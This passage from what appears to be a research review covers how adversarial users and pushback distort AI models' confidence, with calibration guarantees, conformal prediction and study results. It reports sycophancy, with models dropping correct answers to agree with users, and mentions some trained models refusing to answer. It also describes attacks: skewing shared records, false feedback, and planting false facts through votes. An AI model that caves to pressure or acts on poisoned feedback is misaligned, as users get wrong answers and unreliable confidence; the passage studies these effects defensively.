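The system learns quickly because one piece of feedback covers many thresholds. If it shows an answer with a score of 0.7, the user's reaction also reveals the loss under every other threshold up to 0.7. If the system answers all of 100,000 questions, the bound keeps its error rate within about four percentage points of the target with 95% probability. This holds against an adaptive adversary who doesn't know the current threshold.

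Lee and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.4 with another AI agent as the adversary. The agent first asked only hard questions, and the system responded by declining more of them. The agent then mixed hard questions on which the model was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The system still kept its error rate below the 20% target over 15,000 questions. In a separate simulation of ordinary dialogue with a 10% target, the error rate was about 11%, down from 19% when the model answered everything.

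This guarantee is weaker than calibration because it limits only the overall share of wrong answers, and the user can't learn from it which answers are more likely to be right.

### One attacker among many users

When users share a record, one person's questions can affect the confidence levels everyone else sees. Suppose honest users ask 900 questions and the model gets 80% of them right. An attacker adds 100 questions that he knows it will get wrong, all with the same model confidence as the honest users' questions. The model is then right on 720 of the 1,000 questions, so the layer learns to report 72% confidence. Its overall record is perfectly calibrated, but honest users see 72% on answers that are right 80% of the time.

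Calibration limits the damage an attacker can do to honest users. In a calibrated record, the errors on his questions and on theirs must cancel, and each of his questions can contribute an error of at most 1. If he asks 100 questions and honest users ask 900, he can shift the probabilities they receive by at most 11 percentage points on average, plus whatever error the guarantee allows.

But the adversary can do more harm by targeting a confidence level that the model rarely uses. Suppose the model has been 95% confident in only 1,000 of 100,000 answers, and 950 of those were right. If he then finds another 1,000 questions that it answers wrongly with 95% confidence, its accuracy at that level falls to 47.5%, even though he asked only about 1% of all the questions.

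Ordinary differences between questions have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of factual questions in various proportions, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was 5–7% on the easier set, TriviaQA, and 16–21% on the harder one, Natural Questions. Someone who asked only questions like those in Natural Questions would get about twice as many wrong answers as the target allows.

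Groups can separate these cases. If the layer kept one record for the attacker and another for everyone else, it would learn to forecast 0% for his questions and 80% for theirs. The operator doesn't know who the attacker is, but could treat each user as a group. But 100,000 questions from 1,000 users leave only 100 per user, and the guarantee for a record that short allows an error of about 22% per forecast. An attacker could also open a new account for every question, so that none of his accounts builds up a record.

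Broader groups, such as accounts less than a week old or customers who have paid for a year, have more data. They would also keep an attacker who uses new accounts out of the established users' record, though honest newcomers would still share a record with him.

### Missing and false reports

Users who report only some outcomes can distort the record without lying. Suppose the model gets 800 of 1,000 answers correct, and users report all 200 mistakes but only half of the correct answers. The log then contains 400 correct answers out of 600, and the layer learns to output a confidence of 67% instead of 80%.

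The operator can avoid this by choosing at random which answers to check. Checking 10% of 100,000 answers gives 10,000 reliable outcomes. With the usual exponent, that is enough for an error of about 5% per forecast.

Researchers have studied missing outcomes mainly in online conformal prediction, a family of methods that give a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one, for example, 90% of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee when the system learns the right answer only with a fixed probability in each round. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers systems that learn the right answer only if it was in the set. In both cases a known rule determines which outcomes the system learns, whereas a chat user can choose what to report.

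The basic conformal method also shows what false reports do. The system gives a set of every answer whose score is below a threshold, and more plausible answers have lower scores. With a target of 90%, it raises the threshold by nine small steps after a miss, when the set leaves out the correct answer, and lowers it by one step after a hit. If the threshold gets high enough, the set includes every possible answer and misses stop, so the threshold must come down. Since the threshold can't keep moving in either direction, there must be about nine hits for every miss. This works even if an adversary sees each set before choosing the outcome, but it controls only the overall rate of misses.

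The argument assumes that users report truthfully. If they hide half of the misses, the reported rate still settles at 10%, but the true rate is 20%. If they instead report 5% of the hits as misses, the true miss rate falls to about 5% and the sets become larger than necessary. If they report more than 10% of the hits as misses, the threshold keeps rising until every set contains every possible answer.

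*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyses such lies and proposes two fixes. One ignores reports that can't be true, such as a report that the set missed the right answer when it contained every possible answer. The other sometimes deliberately shows a set containing every possible answer or none. The system then knows whether the right answer is in the set, so it can estimate how often reports are false.

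If each report is false with the same probability below one half, these test rounds let the system bring the miss rate back to its target in the long run. Against a deliberate liar, the error may never disappear, because he might recognise the tests by their empty or complete sets, report truthfully on those and lie about the rest. A chat assistant's operator could use less obvious tests by checking users' votes on answers it has already verified.

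Lee and colleagues' guarantee also covers reported errors. In their main experiments, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, made the reports, and it disagreed with human judges on about 8% of answers. This disagreement rate is nearly as high as the 10% error rate the reports were supposed to control.

Even tests of code can mislead, because a user who writes them can include ones that correct code fails. The risk is greater if the operator also trains the model on users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single ordinary user can then plant false facts in the model for everyone, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes.

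### When person and model exchange estimates

So far the assistant has given one number per question, but in a conversation it can revise its estimate after the user replies. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* studies a structured version of this. Each day a doctor and a model receive different information about a new patient and take turns giving a probability. They stop when their estimates are within a chosen distance of each other, and the outcome is then revealed to both.

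The protocol requires "conversation calibration", which means that each party's estimates must be calibrated even when the days are grouped by what the other party has just said. For example, on the days when the doctor says 40% and the model replies 60%, the event must happen 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and at every stage of the conversation, though a small error is allowed and the other party's numbers may be rounded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, also ask for calibration at every turn, but they don't group by the user's last estimate.

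If both parties meet this requirement, long disagreements must be rare. On the days in the example, replacing 40% with 60% lowers the average squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. Suppose the parties still disagree by more than ten percentage points on at least a tenth of all days. Each message then lowers the average squared error over all days by at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1,000 such messages.

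When calibration is imperfect, the proof limits the exchange to 2,000 messages on 90% of days. The final estimates are also more accurate than either party's first estimate. But the method takes about a billion days to reach the required calibration, ignoring constants. If the doctor and the model exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the limit falls to about 100 messages.

The model can meet its half of the requirement whatever the other party does. Suppose users say they are 95% sure whenever they disagree with the assistant, but are right only half the time. A conversation-calibrated assistant can't keep giving in to them, because the estimates it gives after hearing "95%" have to match what happens. But it needs to learn the outcomes of many such conversations, and if it keeps one record for all users, it will treat a reliable expert who says 95% the same way it treats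 these users.

The only result for a single conversation assumes two ideal Bayesians who start with the same correct prior probabilities for every possible case. There is at least a 90% chance that their estimates come within ten percentage points of each other in at most 3,000 messages.

Two parties can agree without combining what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each party sees one of two fair coins and estimates the probability that the coins differ. Both say 50% and agree immediately, although together they could have known the answer for certain.

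The paper rules this out by requiring that, whenever some rule using both parties' information beats a constant forecast, one party can also beat that forecast using only their own information. Under this condition and a somewhat stronger form of conversation calibration, the final forecasts are nearly as accurate as those of the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use both parties' information.

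These protocols assume that both parties report their estimates in good faith. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) drops this assumption for the AI. In its model, a doctor consults several AI systems, each favouring a different company's drugs. If the doctor's interests are close to a weighted combination of the systems' interests, competition between the systems can benefit her nearly as much as a system that shared her goals. The result protects a user from biased assistants but doesn't help an assistant whose user is dishonest.

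## What happens to language models' confidence when users push back?

In tests on small open models, a single message of disagreement often makes the model's confidence much less reliable. Newer models are better at keeping right answers, but tests of them mostly record answers rather than calibration. Some models instead keep a wrong answer when the user corrects it. Nearly all of these experiments use scripted messages, so they provide only weak evidence about users who adapt to the model's replies.

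### Giving in and being miscalibrated

Pushback can change a model's answers, and it can also leave its confidence miscalibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 80 right. The user then disputes every answer, and the model abandons 40 of the right ones. If its confidence stays at 80%, that is now 40 points too high. If its confidence drops to 40%, the model is perfectly calibrated but has lost half of its right answers. If the model instead keeps all its answers and lowers its confidence to 40%, its confidence is 40 points too low.

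Models can switch answers under pressure and also become highly confident in the new answer. In the peer-pressure experiments of *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that switched to a suggested answer gave it a probability of about 0.92, up from about 0.06 beforehand. Rescaling the probabilities to make the models less confident never brought back the original answer, because rescaling doesn't change which option is most likely.

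### One message of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues asked three small open models short factual questions and replied to each answer with one of eight scripted messages, chosen at random. Some only expressed doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), one was an insult, and one suggested another answer. The researchers compared the calibration error of the first and second answers.

They measured confidence by likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. For example, an answer with two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, has a confidence of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}=0.6$. The table shows the calibration error per answer, in percentage points, for two of the models. SciQ is a set of science questions.

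| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, first answer | Second answer | Gemma 2 9B, first answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4 | 26.4 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| SciQ | 7.3 | 21.6 | 15.0 | 21.1 |
| Natural Questions | 24.1 | 35.0 | 22.4 | 26.2 |

Llama became overconfident because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, without a matching drop in confidence. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the message, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

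### Different measures, different results

Besides using likelihood, a tester can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a number, or by asking whether its answer is true and taking the probability it gives to "true", a measure known as P(True). In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared these measures on the same conversations. Like Zhang and colleagues, Tran tested Qwen2.5-7B and used questions from TriviaQA. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error before and after pushback.

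| Measure | Zhang and colleagues | Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 24.1 → 33.4 | 23.0 → 41.1 |
| Stated confidence | 43.6 → 58.2 | 49.7 → 37.5 |
| P(True) | 31.4 → 38.3 | 22.0 → 20.3 |

Both studies found that likelihood gets worse, but they found opposite effects on stated confidence. They used different prompts and messages (Tran's user always argued for a wrong answer), so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters. The lower error for stated confidence in Tran's data isn't much of an improvement. The model's stated confidence averaged 28% when it was right 59% of the time, and 10% when it was right 44% of the time, so it was about 30 points too low in both cases.

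Confidence scores are also more useful when they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Likelihood ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time before pushback and 63% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. P(True) stayed at about 85%.

Tran also separated the user's disagreement from the answer the user proposes. Qwen2.5-7B first got 119 of 200 questions right.

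| The user's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

When users suggested the right answer, the model corrected 70% of its wrong answers, and when they suggested a wrong one, it changed 65% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy after a suggestion depends mainly on whether the user is right, at 83% with the right suggestion and 21.5% with the wrong one. To stay calibrated, the model would need information about how reliable the user is, much as a listener given filtered evidence needs to know how the speaker selects it.

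### Probes and decoding

Zhang and colleagues corrected the language model's confidence with a probe, a small network that computes a probability from the model's internal activity. They sorted each turn's answers into bins by likelihood and trained the probe to output the accuracy of each answer's bin. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probe's second-turn error was 2.3 points, compared with 26.4 for likelihood.

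The probe had to be trained on each turn separately. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on all turns together, its error was 8.4 points over the whole record but 21.3 points on the second turn. Errors at different turns had partly cancelled out, as errors on tax and medical questions can in a record that isn't multicalibrated. The successful probe in effect treats each turn as a group.

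A probe also needs to be trained on conversations that include pushback. Tran trained one only on first answers, and its error rose from 11.8 to 26.0 points after the user argued for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' probe worked nearly as well on new sets of questions, but the user's messages still came from the same list of eight. They also ended each conversation once the model changed its answer, so the results for later turns exclude conversations in which it did so early.

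The probe changes only the confidence estimate. To keep pushback from changing the answer, Zhang and colleagues also changed how the model chooses each token. Their method scores the five most likely candidates, with a weight of 40% on the model's own probability and 60% on the probe's confidence. In later turns, it brings back the candidates from the first turn and adds the two scores of any candidate that appears in both lists. This favours a first answer that the model still considers likely. With this method, Llama's accuracy stayed fairly stable over repeated pushback. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

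### Several rounds of persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. Each model received up to four rounds of messages written by GPT-4o to persuade it of the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers asked for the model's current answer in a separate question, which they left out of the conversation history.

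When Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, changed its answer, it did so after the first message 82.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini kept its answers longest, but the basic set of messages still moved it from a right answer to a wrong one on 57% of the medical questions, compared with 16% of the general ones. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Qwen 2.5 72B changed its answers more often than the 7B version.

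The researchers then asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5 along with each answer. Resistance fell on average in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, although in people, reflecting on an opinion can strengthen it. For Qwen 2.5 7B on hate speech, the share of questions on which it resisted the basic messages fell from 61% to 5%. Exceptions included Mistral 7B on medicine, whose share rose from 5% to 28%. Asking for confidence can therefore change the behaviour being tested, so a developer who plans to show users confidence scores should test the model with that request in place. Stated confidence tended to decline over several rounds before a model changed its answer, so it gave some warning.

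Extra training had equally uneven effects. Huang and colleagues used 400 conversations in which persuasion had succeeded to train each model to resist it. The table shows the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over subjects and types of message. The middle column shows the results of a simple instruction to keep correct answers when a user argues against them.

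| Model | Untrained | With the instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |

All the persuasion in this experiment was for wrong answers, so a model could get a perfect score by never changing its mind.

### Newer models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine models that reason at length before answering. Whenever a model got a multiple-choice question right, the researchers sent it eight challenges in random order. GPT-5.1 kept the right answer throughout on 545 of 578 questions, and Claude 4.5 did so on 317 of 664. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the most effective challenges against every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least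 effective.

Li and colleagues also measured confidence from token probabilities. The scores averaged 93.5% and varied little, and right answers scored higher than wrong ones in only 57% of comparisons. These figures don't determine the calibration error, since a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is calibrated even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

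*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) covers some of the newest models. In one test, a student shows the model a correct solution to a problem about forces in a structure and insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work 96.5% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. Models sometimes rejected correct solutions even to problems they could solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 25.5% of the problems it had solved itself, compared with 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon.

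These results concern answers, not confidence. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tracked calibration error by turn in three frontier models, but it used neutral requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" instead of pushback. GPT-5.2's error rose from 0.36 to 0.63 over five turns, while the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The study used only 15 questions per model, and a third of them had no single correct answer. A control experiment suggests the figures are unreliable. When Harshavardhan asked Gemini the same questions in separate chats, its error fell from 0.33 on the first repetition to almost zero on the second, although nothing carried over between chats.

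None of these three studies of newer models measures calibration error under hostile pressure, so they don't show whether a frontier model that keeps more of its correct answers also expresses an appropriate level of confidence in them.

### Reacting too much and too little

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far advice should move a model. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The odds on the first answer should fall from 4 to 1 to

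$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.2\times0.7}\approx1.7,$$

which is a probability of 63%. The model should lose some confidence but keep its answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how models respond to pushback at Google DeepMind. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them another model's answer and how accurate that model was. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could vary both freely. They also varied whether the model being tested could see its own first answer.

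Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its mind in 13% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 33% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer made it overconfident by 21 points even when it received no advice. But it also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, which in the example would take it from 80% to about 37% and change the answer. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information on a question with two options, but the model still usually changed its answer when its initial confidence was below 77%. Advice that agreed with it had roughly the right effect. In a normal chat the first answer is visible, and there the overconfidence and the overreaction partly cancelled, leaving the model overconfident by about 9 points after opposing advice.

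A model's confidence can also depend on whether an opinion comes from the user or a third party. *BASIL* (2025) proposes comparing the model's probability when a third party holds an opinion with its probability when the user holds it. Any additional shift when the user holds it is sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user at the expense of the truth. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, made a similar comparison with frontier models. They suggested an answer that differed from the model's own, and the suggestion was right in half of the cases.

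| Who made the suggestion | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it | Claude Opus 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 78% | 21% |
| A source described as reliable | 98% | 27% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from sources such as experts and textbooks. Instructions to be less sycophantic made models less responsive to these sources too, even though the instructions mentioned only users. Pleasing the user doesn't seem to be the main reason models defer, because telling them that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference.

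Training can strengthen this link between resisting wrong answers and ignoring right ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each point. They scored each reply by how many right answers it and its continuations contained. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using examples of resisting a wrong answer, examples of accepting a right one, or an equal mix. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

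| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the model only to resist pushback didn't help it keep right answers in this test, and some training runs produced models that refused to answer. The balanced version did best on both counts. An analysis of a smaller model trained the same way suggests that it compares how plausible it rates its own answer and the proposed one, and that how confident either speaker sounds has little effect.

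More recent work has also found that training a model to resist pressure can make it ignore good evidence. In *Resist and Update* (2026), a model trained only to resist withstood every new wording of the pressure, but it changed its answer in response to good evidence only 1% of the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that the trade-off often remains even when researchers train for both resistance and updating. But it isn't inevitable, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that it arises partly because testers cut replies short. When small models had room to finish their reasoning, resisting pushback and accepting correction became separate behaviours.

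### From scripts to a worst-case test

A user who disputes an answer can change which answer the model gives, and so what its confidence is about, though he can't change the facts. In the forecasting game's terms, Zhang and colleagues' random messages are even weaker than an oblivious adversary, who can pick the most damaging sequence in advance. Suppose seven of eight messages leave a model with a calibration error of 5 points and the eighth raises it to 40. A test that chose messages at random would measure an error of at most about 9 points, while a user who always sent the eighth would produce an error of 40.

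Letting the user choose when to stop can also make a model's calibration worse. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5's answers were right 86% of the time, averaged over eight rounds. But it answered 347 of the 664 questions wrong at least once, so a user who stopped at the first wrong answer would end with a wrong answer on 52% of the questions. If the model's confidence was still about 90% when the user stopped, it would be overconfident by about 40 points. Li and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover attackers who react to the model's replies.

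A worst-case test would need to let an attacker choose the questions, read each reply, and decide what to say next and when to stop. The attacker would have to aim for the largest calibration error rather than the most changed answers, because the model may report suitably low confidence in the answers that are easiest to change. The test would record confidence at every turn, including after the model changes its answer. It would also include users who are right, so that a model couldn't pass by ignoring all pushback.

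The tester would then have to repeat the best attack on new questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 50% confidence every time, and the tester tries 100 attacks in 100 conversations each. By luck alone, the most successful attack will appear to cause an error of about 14 points. Even if an attack still works on new questions, the error it causes is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a better attacker might cause a larger one.
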